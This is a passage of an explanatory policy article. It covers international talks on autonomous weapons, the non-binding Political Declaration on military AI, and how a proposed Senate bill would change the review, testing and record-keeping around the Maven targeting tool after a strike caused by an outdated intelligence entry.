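Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. The United States has long opposed a new treaty, and in late 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that most countries supported.

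No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force by early December. Even a protocol that delegates adopted in November could not have bound CENTCOM in 2026, because a protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it and binds only states that accept it.

The talks would not have regulated Maven in any case, because the experts' working definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. That could include targeting software linked to a missile, but not if an officer gives the order to fire. The General Assembly discusses other military uses of AI in a separate process, to which the ICRC sent its recommendations on decision-support tools. That process has so far produced reports and meetings but no rules.

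The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers tools that only recommend targets. The State Department launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The department described military AI as including decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence data. Endorsing governments pledge to give AI tools well-defined uses, test them throughout their life, and train personnel to avoid automation bias.

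Such training should prevent the kind of misplaced trust that Bloomberg reported at Minab. But the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors or complaints procedure. The United States has also become less interested in such promises. In February 2026, weeks before the war, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States did not.

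### A Maven nomination under the Senate text

Suppose the Senate text were law, its regulations were complete, and Maven again placed the walled compound near the top of a list because of a seven-year-old entry. The process would change as follows:

| Step | What would change |
|---|---|
| Maven finds and ranks the compound | Very little, though a language model's summary would have to cite its sources |
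| Intelligence agencies vet the description | Nothing; a commander could still skip this |
| Staff use Maven to validate the target | Maven would need prior review and testing, and would have to record the data and what staff did |
| A lawyer advises and an officer approves | The regulations would make the decision-maker easier to identify, but set no minimum time or evidence |
| Staff plan the strike and estimate civilian harm | AI that helps to plan the strike would need the same review, with no new limit on casualties |
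| Investigators examine the result | They would have better records, and errors would go into the repository |

Testers would have the best chance of saving the compound's civilians long before anyone nominated it as a target, by planting outdated entries in an exercise and discovering that Maven did not flag them. The bill's general testing language would support such an exercise but does not mention it, and a tester who measured only how quickly Maven found real headquarters might miss this failure.

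During the campaign, the summary's citation would give the officer a reason to ask how old the entry was, but the bill would not require an answer before the strike. Congress could change that with two short amendments that add target nomination to the tasks in Section 1647 and require every citation under Section 1650 to show when an analyst last checked the source.
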